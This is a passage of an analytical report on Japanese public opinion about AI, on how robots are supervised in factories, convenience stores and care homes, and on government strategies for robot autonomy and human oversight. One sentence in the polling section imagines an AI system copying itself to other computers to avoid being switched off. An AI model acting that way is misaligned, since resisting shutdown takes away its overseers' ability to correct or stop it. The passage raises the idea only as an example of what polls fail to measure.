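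Low trust in regulation may help explain which Japanese people worry about AI, but causation could also run the other way, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to doubt the regulator. Low trust does not explain how much the Japanese worry compared with other nations. Trust in national regulation was 29 points higher in Germany than in Japan, yet the two publics were equally concerned. Americans trusted their country to regulate AI slightly more than the Japanese trusted theirs, yet almost twice as many Americans were mainly concerned.

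#### Low use

Generative AI use is low in Japan. The science journalist 小岩井 (Koiwai, 2026) reported an official survey, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, in which 26.7% of Japanese respondents had ever used generative AI, compared with 59.2% of Germans, 68.8% of Americans and 81.2% of Chinese. In Jiji's June 2026 survey, 30.8% said they used it. The two surveys used different methods, so the Japanese figures don't show how fast use has grown.

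Pew's data from the same months don't support the idea that low use of generative AI explains Japanese worry. The Japanese were no more concerned than Germans, who were more than twice as likely to have used generative AI, and much less concerned than Americans. If unfamiliarity made people worry, the Japanese should have been the most concerned of the three. However, three countries are too few to prove that use has no effect.

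Low use of AI could better explain why the Japanese expect few benefits from it. *Public perceptions of AI's risks and benefits* reports a web survey of 1,377 people in Japan in December 2023. Respondents who knew more about AI expected more benefits but were no less concerned about its risks. Teaching people to use AI, the most feasible remedy according to the Sasakawa article, might therefore raise enthusiasm without reducing worries.

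Two common reasons people gave for not using AI, neither of them a fear of it, support the same conclusion. In the official figures that the Sasakawa article cites, about 40% said that AI was not necessary in their lives, and slightly more said that they did not know how to use it. Employers may be partly responsible for this lack of knowledge, because workers in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support from their organisations for learning about AI in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey.

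The secretariat of the Consumer Commission, a body within Japan's Cabinet Office, surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI online in February 2026, and more than half said they trusted the technology. The result cannot represent the public, since people who distrust a chatbot often stop using it or never start. The survey also took equal numbers of men and women from each of seven age groups, so users over 70 counted as much as the far more numerous users in their twenties.

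The Sasakawa explanations account for low Japanese enthusiasm better than they account for fear, and there is less fear than the word "pessimism" suggests.

### Questions about losing control

The claim that Japan worries less about machines acting on their own needs evidence from polls on that question. A limited search in English found no national poll that asked the Japanese public about losing control of AI, human extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) or AI acting without human approval. Such polls may exist in Japanese. Until one is found, the public's view of catastrophic risk is unknown and can't be cited to explain why Japan is quiet on the subject.

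The existing questions are poor measures of attitudes to AI autonomy. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which probably makes people think of a translation app or a phone assistant, and Pew asks about daily life. A person could be relaxed about both and still be horrified by a system that copied itself to other computers to avoid being switched off. People can also worry about AI without worrying about its autonomy. The Kyodo respondents who wanted stricter regulation may have been thinking of leaked personal data, which was prominent in the news at the time, and the Yomiuri respondents were thinking about people who misuse AI to deceive others.

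Respondents to the 2023 web survey thought that AI judges more fairly than people but less flexibly. A person with this view might let software mark an exam but want a human to decide whether a sick student may retake it. This finding suggests that acceptance of AI depends on the kind of decision, but the survey did not ask who should make the final decision.

The closest earlier evidence is Nomura's 2013 survey, in which about half of the 100 Japanese respondents wanted to restrict robots, but this was long before chatbots became common.

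Pollsters would need to explain the subject before asking about it. In Pew's survey, 53% of Japanese respondents had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in the 25 countries surveyed. Yet in the web survey just over a year earlier, 75% did not know the meaning of any of seven terms, including "generative AI". A question about superintelligence would also have to offer "not sure" as an answer, because many respondents would be hearing of the idea for the first time. Tokyo's government has begun a survey of residents, *都民の AI に関する意識調査* ("Survey of Tokyo Residents' Attitudes to AI", 2026), and intends to repeat it, so it could track how opinion on such questions shifts as AI changes.

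## How robots are used and supervised in factories, shops and care homes

Polls have not shown whether people in Japan accept machines that act without a person in control. But companies and care homes that use robots have had to decide how closely to supervise them, and their decisions are an imperfect check on what people tell pollsters. A company may pay someone to watch a robot because it believes a human should be in control, or only because the robot often drops things.

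### From taught motions to chosen ones

A technician typically teaches a factory robot by moving its arm to a series of positions with a handheld controller called a teach pendant, recording each position, and setting the speed and path between them. The robot then repeats the sequence, perhaps for years. The Japan Robot Association's *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* ("Robot Industry Vision 2050", 2025) notes that teaching takes specialist knowledge that few people have, and that the result depends on the skill of whoever does it. It adds that a sequence that worked at the developer's site may need adjusting in the factory because the surroundings differ slightly.

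When a learned model determines a robot's motions from camera input, nobody sees the exact motion before it happens. People can check less in advance, so safeguards during the work matter more.

Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines, are a good example of why makers want this change. A harness is floppy and rarely lies in the same shape twice, so a position that a technician recorded for one may miss the next. In a trial announced in July, the telecoms company SoftBank and the robot maker Yaskawa had an AI learn in real time and instruct the robot (SoftBank, 2026). According to Yaskawa (2026), the robot can recognise the condition of each harness and choose a suitable way to grasp and handle it.

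Two days later, the company announced a more ambitious system in *MOTOMAN NEXT AI Robot's Agentic Robot System Powered by Gemini Robotics* (2026). The robot uses a Google DeepMind model to assess conditions on site, devise its own procedure and carry it out. Yaskawa explained that such a robot "does not wait for detailed instructions from humans", so the operator supplies only the objective. On its page *Physical AI*, the company's American arm advertises the same range under the heading "From Automation to Autonomy" and promises that the robots adapt to changes in lighting or part position without anyone rewriting code.

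Yaskawa's rival Fanuc uses similar language about its robots but describes a more traditional role for their operators. FANUC America (2026) wrote of robots that "see, reason, and act", and Payne (2026), in *FANUC partners NVIDIA on industrial robotics AI*, contrasted them with robots that follow rigid, pre-programmed paths. But according to ipcm's *FANUC And NVIDIA Drive the Next Generation of Industrial Automation* (2026), users still program and control the robots with real or virtual teach pendants, now connected to a simulation of the factory. Yaskawa's operators, by contrast, set goals. The difference may be partly marketing, since NVIDIA (2026) announced that both companies intend to join the same coalition to build open AI models for robots.

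In both accounts, the person does most of the work before the robot moves and does not approve each motion, so they are "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". This is weak evidence about Japanese attitudes in particular, because about 70% of the industry's shipments go abroad, according to the Japan Robot Association, and the makers have to appeal to foreign buyers at least as much as to Japanese ones.

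Yaskawa uses such robots itself. Its Robot Plant No. 5 in Kitakyushu has been in full operation since July 2026, and AI robots there do work that used to rely on people, according to Yaskawa's company magazine (2026). Software tracks every process in real time, and driverless carts take parts to different destinations depending on which machines are busy. The company called it a factory that "thinks" and "moves" by itself. Yaskawa has an interest in advertising the plant, but it also bears the cost if the robots fail.

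People working near factory robots depend more on physical safeguards than on a supervisor. Many robots stand behind fences. Collaborative robots, which share a space with workers, often stop when they detect contact. The Japan Robot Association pointed out that the robot has already hit somebody by then, which can hurt. It also reported that people working beside robots could not predict what the robots would do next and had trouble concentrating on their work. It gave no figures, but the complaint does not fit the view that Japanese workers are at ease with autonomous machines. The association recommended that robots signal what they are about to do. Without such signals, robots that choose their own motions could make the problem worse.

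### Robots in Tokyo and operators in Manila

Convenience stores combine autonomy with teleoperation. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks from stores' chilled back rooms. It has deployed more than 300 robots with major chains, according to the Amazon Web Services post *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*.

The robot normally picks up the drinks and shelves them without help, while remote staff monitor it. If a can falls over or ends up in the wrong place, a remote staff member puts on a virtual-reality headset, takes control of the arm and fixes the problem. The shop's employees do not have to do anything, according to The Robot Report's account of an earlier model.

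Many of these remote operators are in the Philippines. A 2025 investigation by the magazine Rest of World, excerpted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, found that around 60 people in a Manila office monitor and control robots in over 300 stores around the clock. They step in about 4% of the time, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. Telexistence had earlier told the South China Morning Post that its robots could work without help 98% of the time, which implies half as much human help, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

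Holistic News, citing the same investigation, reported that one operator supervises up to 50 robots at once. The usual number is probably lower. If the 60 operators are the whole staff and each works 40 hours a week, they cover 2,400 hours in total. Spread evenly across the 168 hours in a week, that puts about 14 operators on duty at any moment, each watching about 21 of the 300 robots. If all 60 are on duty together, each watches five.

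The rate of intervention also limits how many robots one person can handle. If a running robot needs help 4% of the time, 25 running robots will on average take up all of one operator's time (25 × 0.04 = 1). At 2%, the limit would be 50. The practical limit is lower in both cases, because two robots sometimes fail at once and one has to wait. An operator could still watch 50 robots at the 4% rate if many of them were idle, which is plausible because The Robot Report put each machine's work at the equivalent of one to three hours of human labour a day.

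### Preference or technical limits

Telexistence keeps operators because its robots cannot yet recover from every mistake. In a joint announcement with the American company Physical Intelligence, Telexistence (2025) said that some errors were unpredictable and that there were many ways to recover from them. One difficult case is a drink that has rolled over inside a display shelf. The two companies want to make these recoveries fully autonomous by training AI models on recordings of the operators' work. According to Slashdot's summary of the Rest of World report, the Filipino operators are training the systems meant to replace them.

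A trial with Amazon's engineers gives some idea of how far off that is for harder tasks. Telexistence's current robots turn camera images directly into movements. The engineers tried a model called DreamZero, which also predicts what the cameras should see next. In a simulator, the best version picked up a coloured block 45% of the time. After training on recordings from the real robot, it failed every time in the same simulator, largely because the simulated robot's joints did not match the real one's. The recordings were also poor. Human reviewers rejected 91 of 183 demonstrations, in some of which the robot sat idle or the operator picked up the wrong colour (Owens, 2026, *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future*).

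These results concern an experimental model, and the robots now in stores do a narrower job far more reliably. But Telexistence is moving to more varied work and plans to put a humanoid called Astra into Seven-Eleven stores in 2029. News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores* reported that humanoids for shops appeared at a retail event in Tokyo in October 2026. If a robot fails at half of its new tasks, someone has to be ready to take over, regardless of what customers think about autonomy.

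Cost matters as well. The Manila operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot, while Holistic News put the Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month. Remote work also avoids relocating workers across borders, an aim that the Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) described as a driving force behind the Philippine company that employs the operators. Robertson and others have linked Japan's enthusiasm for robots to its reluctance to admit foreign workers. In this case the robots let Japanese shops employ foreign workers who stay abroad, rather than replacing them.

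The robots in the stores work in back rooms where customers hardly see them, so they are a poor test of what the public will accept. Robots serving at the till would be a better test. At a government committee meeting in February 2026, a member named Tomioka, very probably Telexistence's chief executive, predicted that shops could introduce robots for cooking sooner than for the till, because the obstacles at the till were largely not technical. The minutes do not record what those obstacles were. They could include customers' dislike of a robot cashier, but also rules on selling alcohol or the handling of complaints.

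Some Japanese robots are designed to be controlled by a person. At an experimental café in Tokyo's Nihombashi district, about 70 people who have difficulty going out to work serve customers through remote-controlled robots. "These are not AI robots; they are operated by real people", according to Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections*. One of the operators, who uses a wheelchair, took the job because she loves talking to people. Fully autonomous robots would defeat the café's purpose, which is to give people work and company, so its use of human operators is not evidence that its customers distrust autonomous machines.

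Delivery robots on pavements fall between these cases. They already operate in limited areas, following a 2023 change to the traffic law. The Japan Robot Association wrote that they need remote control or monitoring to save labour safely, and expected remote control to remain important where a robot faces complicated judgements. As in the shops, a company that needs one operator for each robot saves no labour. A shop robot can leave a fallen can until an operator puts on a headset, but a delivery robot has to stop by itself when a child steps in front of it, and the operator can only decide what it should do next. The number of robots per operator therefore depends on how often they need help and how long each can safely stand still.

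Teleoperation in Japan mostly looks like a stage on the way to autonomy. Another committee member, Hashimoto, recommended using remote-controlled robots to collect the know-how of Japanese workplaces so that AI could learn it. If companies kept their operators after the robots could work without them, that would be good evidence of a real preference for human control, but Telexistence intends to stop using operators at that point.

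### Care robots in surveys and in use

Japan has the most to gain from robots in care, which is also where people have the closest contact with them. Chiba University put the expected shortage of care workers at about 570,000 by 2040. Its survey of older people, family members, care staff and robot developers found broad openness to home-care robots. The survey covered 4,890 people, but the results come from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers, about a quarter of the total.

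Among users, those under 65 were the most willing to use a robot, both for their own care and for a relative's. This age difference matters because most people who need care are over 65. Women were slightly more willing than men, as were people who followed news about robots or wanted to try new ones compared with those who did not. People interested in robots were probably more likely to answer the survey, so it may overstate the public's willingness.

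Developers were mainly concerned about safety and privacy. In both groups, supporters of robots thought it important to protect privacy and wanted to take part in developing the robots. Users' trust also depended on who would receive their data. About 80% were willing to share it with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. These companies would need the data to improve their robots' autonomy, which is how Telexistence uses its recordings from shops.

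In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright described a Japanese care home that tried out three robots. Staff stopped using Hug, a machine for lifting people, within days because it took too long to wheel from room to room. Paro, a robot seal, was more popular, but staff had to watch over it because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another refused to eat or go to bed without it. The humanoid Pepper could lead an exercise session by itself, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

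The robot in the care home trial could run through its routine unaided, but it still took up the time of the person it was supposed to free. An operator can supervise a shop robot from another country, but the care home robot needed a supervisor in the room because the difficulty was how people reacted to it, not how it moved. The trial could therefore disappoint even if residents did not dislike robots.

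Wright's fieldwork dates from the 2010s, and robots have improved a great deal since then. He also cited a national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, of which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019. That figure is too old to describe current adoption, but it shows that most care homes still had no robots after decades of publicity. This is consistent with the Chiba results, since people can be willing to use a robot that their care home finds too expensive or too slow.

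Mori, who spoke about care at the committee meeting, said cost was still the main obstacle in February 2026. Care homes wanted a mobile robot that could recognise a resident's condition and put off cleaning a room if necessary, so they apparently wanted it to have a small amount of autonomy. A robot that only cleaned would not pay for itself, so Mori suggested one that also carried supplies and meals.

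### What the industry wants

Despite the Japanese public's reputation for being comfortable with robots, the Japan Robot Association, which represents robot makers, complained in its Vision that Japanese demands for safety are so high that developers concentrate on risk at the expense of usefulness. It wrote that people accept that another person may bump into them but expect a robot to get out of the way, and attributed this to a tendency to demand perfection from inanimate things.

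The association blamed the public's readiness to hold developers responsible, for instance by criticising them on social media, rather than fear of lawsuits. It compared 472 product liability cases in Japan, counted up to May 2022, with 57,632 in American federal courts in a single year. The Japanese figure comes from a consumer agency's collection and the American one from court statistics, so the real difference may be smaller. A trade association has an interest in describing the public as too demanding, but it would have had just as much reason to tell investors that Japan loves robots.

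The association's proposed remedies treat affection and control as separate matters. It said that people should remain able to control robots, so that users do not feel uneasy, and that designers should make robots likeable enough for people to grow attached to them as they would to a neighbour. It also recommended education to make people of all ages feel more familiar with robots, which suggests that *Astro Boy* had not already achieved this.

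The association wanted society to see robots as tools that make jobs easier and do not subjugate people. But it also suggested that some workers might prefer to follow instructions from an AI or a robot, because this would free them from the strain of thinking. These workers would take part in the task without leading it, which is hard to reconcile with the government's idea of a human in the lead.

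The association described safety for robots that use AI as still a matter of trial and error. Engineers normally assess risk by listing what a machine might do, estimating the harm and adding safeguards. The list becomes much longer when the machine may move in unforeseen ways. The association therefore proposed levels of coexistence between people and robots, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. A robot's level would depend on how much a person has to teach it and how actively it adapts to people's movements. Each level would have its own design guidelines, with government-led certification to a single standard and insurance for the remaining risk.

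Members of the February 2026 committee, which advised the economy ministry on its AI robotics strategy, had similar worries. Serizawa said that nobody can predict how a robot will move around an unfamiliar object if AI generates the motion, and asked for standards, certification and evaluation methods to ease the burden of risk assessment on each workplace. Ishida, who spoke for the construction industry, asked twice for a new safety category between industrial and service robots, because existing rules were not written with unmanned building sites in mind. The chair, Harada, called risk assessment the biggest problem for AI robots, including humanoids, and said that users were having to improve their safety arrangements after installation.

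These requests were not simply for lighter or heavier regulation. Ishida wanted both looser rules and a new category, and Serizawa wanted standards partly to make robots easier to introduce. The members also complained about prices, a shortage of training data and a lack of skilled staff. In the published summary, none of them mentioned the public's fondness for robots as an advantage or its fear of them as an obstacle.

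Some members suggested using robots in jobs where mistakes matter less. Fujii, who spoke about waste disposal, thought sorting rubbish was a promising place to try them because it does not require perfect accuracy. In June 2025, Hajime Asama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, had also suggested using AI robots in fields that do not demand high reliability. Asama distinguished safety, which is a property of the technology, from a person's peace of mind. Engineers can make a robot safer without putting people at ease, so a certified robot might still make them nervous.

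A group discussing physical AI at a workshop in August 2026 applied the same caution to design, concluding that designers should first find the range within which they can make a robot safe, and then build it to work within that range. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, hosts the group's slides, which record the participants' conclusions and not an official policy. The participants were thinking of robots that cook, do housework or care for people. They warned that a robot can complete its task and still be unsafe, and that hazards may be indirect, as when a robot breaks a plate and leaves a sharp edge.

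The group proposed describing the range partly by how autonomous the robot is and how far people intervene, and partly by how many kinds of task it handles. Possible safeguards included human oversight, a conventional control system that takes over from the AI, and a mode in which the robot stops when somebody comes near. The group did not want designers to choose the safest possible robot in every case, because nobody would want to buy a machine with too many restrictions.

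The requirements depend on who comes into contact with the robot. They are lowest where nobody does, higher where only qualified people do, and highest in the home, where a maker can't rely on an instruction such as "keep children away". By this reasoning, a company can give a robot more freedom in a fenced factory cell or a store's back room than in an older person's bedroom, even if the older person likes robots most.

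## What government strategies say about autonomy

Japanese robot makers and their customers have asked the government for standards, subsidies and clear rules on liability. The government's strategies set out how far it wants machines to act by themselves, and why. Because these are public arguments, they are better evidence of which reasons officials expect to persuade people than of what officials privately think. But if Japanese people's ease with robots were an important reason for the policy, officials would probably mention it in the strategies, at least as an advantage over foreign competitors.

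### Plans from before the AI boom

In 2015 the government adopted the New Robot Strategy, a five-year plan to spread robots from factories into areas such as care and farming. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government issued in March 2019, state that people should decide for themselves how to use AI. They also state that the developers, suppliers and users of a system should share responsibility for its results according to the nature of the problem, but they give no formula for dividing it.

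Moonshot Goal 3, a research programme that the government set up in 2020, is much more ambitious about autonomy. It aims to produce robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. One of its targets for 2030 is a robot that more than 90% of people feel comfortable with. Officials probably would not have set this target if they thought the Japanese were already at ease with such machines, although it concerned robots far more capable than any that people had met.

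### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law specifically about AI, on 28 May 2025. The law firm White & Case, in *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, described it as a "fundamental law", which in Japan means one that sets basic policies and broad rules. Under Article 7, companies that develop, supply or use AI must make reasonable efforts to use it to improve their business, and must comply with policies that national or local government makes under the Act. The Act sets no penalty for companies that fail to do so.

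The first of these duties encourages companies to use AI more, and neither limits what a machine may do without a person. The Act mainly organises the government. Article 19 creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet and headed by the prime minister, and Article 18 requires the government to write a basic plan for AI. Article 10 allows for more specific laws later. The Act could therefore support close supervision or almost none, depending on what the headquarters decides and what the plan contains.

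### The first AI Basic Plan

Japan's Cabinet adopted the first *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The phrase describes conditions for business rather than public feeling about AI. White & Case quoted an official overview of the Act that uses a fuller version, about being friendly for developing and using AI.

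Japan's Cabinet wrote that people in Japan did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work, partly because they poorly understood its effects and risks. It called public anxiety about the risks understandable and wanted to dispel it by making AI safe and trustworthy. Its reasons for promoting AI were labour shortages, population decline, weak investment and stagnant wages.

Readers could mistake two phrases in the plan's English translation for cultural arguments. The plan calls for the "creation of public demand for AI robots", which very probably means purchases by public bodies, since the later robot strategy proposes such purchases. It also mentions Japan's "culture and customs", but only as something AI models should reflect.

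The draft budget for fiscal 2026 gives a rough idea of the government's priorities. White & Case reported that it would allocate ¥502.7 billion to AI, including ¥387.3 billion (77%) for a general model for AI robots and other physical AI, and ¥1.1 billion (0.2%) for governance. The gap exaggerates the difference in priority, because training a large model takes a huge amount of computing power, while writing guidance and testing systems mostly takes staff. But the budget does show that the government is funding, not just permitting, efforts to make machines more capable of acting in the physical world.

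The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, calls for the project funded by this money to match the world's top models on a widely used index by 2027. By 2029 the system should be able to carry out real-world tasks, including specialised professional work.

### Ten million robots

The AI Robotics Strategy of March 2026, which ministries revised in May, turned the general ambition into targets. It covers multi-purpose robots that control themselves and can move around, handle objects or both. It excludes self-driving cars and drones because their markets and rules differ. The Cabinet Secretariat expects the world market for multi-purpose robots to reach about ¥60 trillion by 2040. It wants Japan to win more than 30% of that market, or roughly ¥20 trillion, and so stand alongside the United States and China.

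The target of 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040 covers 18 fields, from factories, shops and farms to policing and defence. The roadmaps that the Cabinet Secretariat attached to the strategy give numbers for only some of these fields.

| Field | Robots by 2030 | Robots by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing of varied products in small batches | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
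| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Care | no target | 700,000 |
| Construction, including civil engineering | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |

These targets add up to 6.85 million, so fields without a published number, such as farming and hotels, would have to account for more than 3 million robots. The roadmaps for medicine and food were still to come. In the fields with targets for both years, the number of robots would have to grow from 347,000 to 6.15 million, or by about a third every year for ten years. The ministries calculated the targets assuming they would have all the policy resources they needed.

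Until about 2030, the ministries plan to concentrate on patrolling and moving things, in jobs that don't need great speed or precision. These include carrying parts between machines, cleaning shops and restocking drinks. Work that needs dexterous fingers and more judgement, such as assembling parts or cleaning hotel rooms, comes later. One criterion for choosing early tasks is how much failure is acceptable, which matches earlier advice from experts on waste disposal and robotics.

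### Why earlier strategies fell short

The Cabinet Secretariat admitted that the 2015 strategy and a 2019 plan had not spread robots as widely as the government had hoped. The two policies had strengthened cooperation between companies, universities and the state, and produced individual trials and early successes. But few of these led to mass production and continued use.

It gave two main causes. The first was a lack of capable system integrators, the companies that fit a robot into a particular workplace and keep it running, and too little standardisation and sharing of know-how. The second was a lack of demand. Makers would not invest in mass production without enough customers, and without mass production robots stayed too expensive to attract customers. The new strategy tries to solve this problem by supporting buyers and makers at the same time. Public bodies would buy robots for disaster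 response, construction, defence and research, which would give makers some guaranteed sales.

Any fondness the Japanese public has for robots evidently did not overcome these obstacles, so it has less practical effect than the popular claim implies. The diagnosis might also be incomplete, because officials reviewing their own policies have a reason to prefer causes that a larger budget could fix. A review that concentrated on supply and demand could have missed any dislike of the robots among customers or workers.

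### The reasons for wanting robots

The Cabinet Secretariat justified the strategy by citing the shortage of workers, industrial competition and economic security. The argument about competition is that Japan has fallen behind American companies, which have spent enormous sums on training language models with text from the web, but that robots must also work reliably in real places. Success in robotics therefore depends more on combining AI with hardware, control and safety, and on improving the result with data from use. The ministries think Japan's experience with industrial robots gives it a rare chance here, but warn that it could also lose its existing lead in industrial robots if it responds slowly. The Liberal Democratic Party added that China is mass-producing cheap humanoids, while the United States is developing shared AI models and simulators.

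The ministries want Japan to be able to make essential robot parts and software itself for security reasons. Once robots do a large share of the work, a country that relies on foreign robots in its care homes and warehouses could lose part of its workforce in a trade dispute.

The strategy never appeals to a cultural acceptance of robots. This omission is telling because the strategy describes Japan's advantages at length, including its parts suppliers, operating know-how, high-quality data and tradition of designing for safety. A public that welcomed robots would be an obvious addition to that list, since it would make Japan a better place to try them out. Habuka attributes the push to adopt AI to an ageing population and a robot-friendly culture, but the strategy supports only the first reason.

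The roadmap for care makes it less likely that officials omit acceptance because they take it for granted. In it, the Cabinet Secretariat listed making robots safe and secure enough to win the understanding of people who receive care among the longer-term problems. The police roadmap also plans publicity so that residents will recognise a patrol robot as belonging to the police, but the concern is impersonation rather than dislike of the robots.

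The lack of any mention of culture in the strategies is only moderate evidence against the cultural explanation. Culture could affect policy without being mentioned, for example by making opposition to robots so rare that officials never have to respond to a campaign against them. Comparing Japan with countries that have similar labour shortages would be more informative. If South Korea or Germany adopted a similar plan for similar reasons, there would be little reason to attribute Japan's plan to its culture.

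### Human help as a cost

The ministries want to raise robots' autonomy step by step to make up for labor shortages, and they tend to treat a robot's need for human help as a defect. The Cabinet Secretariat wrote that mobile robots had not yet performed satisfactorily in workplaces because they needed complicated preparation and intermittent attention from staff. It wants small teams to manage many farming and forestry machines at once.

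A patrol robot that uses public roads may count legally as a small remote-controlled vehicle, which a person has to control from a distance. In the security roadmap, the Cabinet Secretariat objected that this requirement limits how much labour the robot can save. It also plans to measure how often people have to step in to help security robots, and how often the robots miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Buyers could then compare robots by how little help they need.

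Such a measure would be useful, but it could favour robots that miss problems. A patrol robot that calls for help only twice a night because it fails to detect some problems would save more labour than one that calls ten times, but it may be more dangerous. Publishing the rate of missed problems as well would reveal this, provided that testers include the rare situations in which a robot most needs help.

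The ministries want people to keep some role in the work. They want disaster-response robots to be easy to operate remotely and to fail safely. In care homes, robots should give people priority when moving around, and a robot that cleans bedrooms should take account of whether a resident is asleep. The Cabinet Secretariat also wants ordinary staff to be able to instruct and adjust robots in everyday language. A shop assistant, for example, might tell a robot which shelves to fill first without approving each movement. Manufacturers and integrators would remain responsible for matters that require safety expertise.

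### Unsolved problems

The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the strategy listed institutional problems that many fields share, including proving and certifying that robots are safe, deciding where each party's responsibility ends, protecting privacy and security, and fitting robots into existing laws. The roadmaps give hotel robots as an example. If a robot breaks a guest's suitcase, it is unclear whom the guest should ask for compensation. The cameras that the robot needs to find its way may also record guests' faces or the inside of their rooms.

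Responsibility is difficult to divide because several companies contribute to one action. If a robot in a shipyard damages a hull, the maker may have supplied a poor camera, the integrator may have set the wrong speed, or the shipyard may have left a cable in the way. The Cabinet Secretariat wants shipbuilders to be able to keep and check records of the AI's decisions and the sensor readings, which would help investigators tell these cases apart. The records might not show why a learned model produced a bad movement, and they would not settle who should pay when nobody was careless.

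Certification conflicts with the plan to improve robots continuously. The strategy depends on a cycle in which robots collect data at work, developers use the data to improve the AI, and better robots spread to more workplaces. A robot may therefore be running different software from the version an inspector approved. The security roadmap mentions a version of this problem with an existing industrial standard. If the standard became compulsory, makers would have to recertify a robot after each upgrade, which would raise its price. Without a new test, however, a buyer cannot be sure that the certificate is still accurate.

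The Cabinet Secretariat is considering making certification a condition of subsidies. This could influence robot makers even without a legal penalty, because those that ignored the standard would lose customers who needed the subsidy. It would have less effect on large companies that could buy robots without one.

The Liberal Democratic Party went further in its white paper, proposing that an expert panel consider whether owners or makers should have to notify the government of AI robots or register them. The panel would also examine liability, safety standards, certification and insurance, to make the law predictable for companies while compensating victims. Registration would go well beyond voluntary guidelines, though the party asked only for a study of whether it is needed. The party wanted to "design trust" through rules, technical controls and public understanding, rather than choose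 between more and less regulation. This suggests the party does not think Japan already has trust in autonomous machines.

### The Second AI Basic Plan

Japan's government replaced its first AI plan after only about six months, mainly because of agentic AI. The Second AI Basic Plan (Cabinet Office, July 2026) describes AI as changing from a tool that helps people write documents into something that can make and carry out decisions for organisations. It keeps the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country, and argues that success with agentic AI now directly affects economic and military strength. The government wants every organisation to rethink its work and decision-making on the assumption that AI is available.

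The government intends to lead by example. It has given 180,000 of its employees access to GENAI, a generative AI system, and plans to add agentic AI to the system. It is also preparing rules for public bodies that introduce AI agents. In the plan, the Cabinet Office promised to study an economy in which AI agents do business with each other.

The plan also adds a principle missing from the first one, which is that organisations should try things, learn from the results and repeat. They should not feel bound by past practice or by the idea that they must never make a mistake. The Japan Robot Association had complained that the public demands perfection from machines, and this principle addresses a similar habit within organisations. This is another sign that officials see caution as the problem Japan needs to overcome.

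#### Chained failures and blurred responsibility

The technical risks in the first plan were misjudgements, invented facts and inappropriate outputs, which a careful reader can often catch before acting on them. As the technology has changed, the Cabinet Office has begun to worry about large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility, and cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself.

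A chain of malfunctions might begin with a supermarket's ordering agent that misreads a sales figure and orders 1,000 crates of milk instead of 100. The dairy's agent accepts the order, a third agent books lorries, and a fourth pays the bill. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the others spread it by working as intended. Requiring a person to approve each order would probably have stopped this one, but it would also have slowed down every correct order.

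The same example shows how responsibility becomes unclear. The supermarket chose the agent but not the number. The developer built the agent but knew nothing about the supermarket's milk, and the dairy had no reason to refuse a valid order. The Cabinet Office promised to keep examining who should bear responsibility when AI causes harm, but it did not adopt the idea of registering robots.

#### Responsible agile governance

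The plan responds to these risks with "responsible agile governance", in which the government repeatedly acts, checks the results and revises its rules, without waiting until it can write a complete set. The Cabinet Office wants three kinds of measures to work together. Ministries should keep reviewing laws and guidelines, including the AI Promotion Act. Developers should build controls into AI systems, and evaluators should test them. Organisations that use AI should train their staff and make clear who is responsible for what.

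The short life of the first plan is a good argument for agile governance. Detailed rules written in December 2025 might have focused on chatbots that invent facts, and would have needed rewriting by the summer. Agile governance works best when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, because the government can then learn from them without much harm. A chained failure may be none of these, and if it spreads through hospitals or banks within minutes, the review comes too late for the people it harmed. Some limits therefore need to apply before anything goes wrong, and the current plan leaves most of these to technical standards and guidelines that officials have yet to write.

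#### Human agency

The Cabinet Office made "human agency" the central ability people should develop, to help them keep responsibility for decisions. It described human agency as the capacity to be accountable for what one decides, which includes setting goals, judging critically and having a sense of one's own worth. The office also plans to re-examine the 2019 principles and explore which judgements people should answer for.

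The ruling Liberal Democratic Party takes a similar view. It wrote that the question of what only humans can do is partly about ability and partly about which values people must ultimately take responsibility for. On this view, better AI does not by itself remove the need for a responsible person. Even if an AI were better than any manager at deciding whom to dismiss, for example, people could still insist that a manager make the decision and explain it.

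However, people can be accountable for work they don't supervise, as a hospital director is for operations the director never watches. Human agency in this sense, like a human in the lead, is therefore compatible with AI that acts alone all day.

### How much control each document asks for

The two 2026 documents generally support each other. The Second AI Basic Plan calls for autonomous robots that work with people and refers to the robot strategy for details. But the two documents approach human control differently.

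| | AI Robotics Strategy | Second AI Basic Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Multi-purpose robots | AI in general, especially agentic AI |
| Autonomy wanted | Increase it in steps to make up for missing workers | Use agentic AI throughout business and government |
| What people do | Give robots their tasks, maintain them and help less often | Remain responsible for decisions |
| Main safeguards | Safe design, certification and clear liability | Repeated review, built-in controls and clear responsibility |
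| Minimum supervision | No general level | No general level; officials are still discussing the concepts of human in, on and in the lead of the loop |

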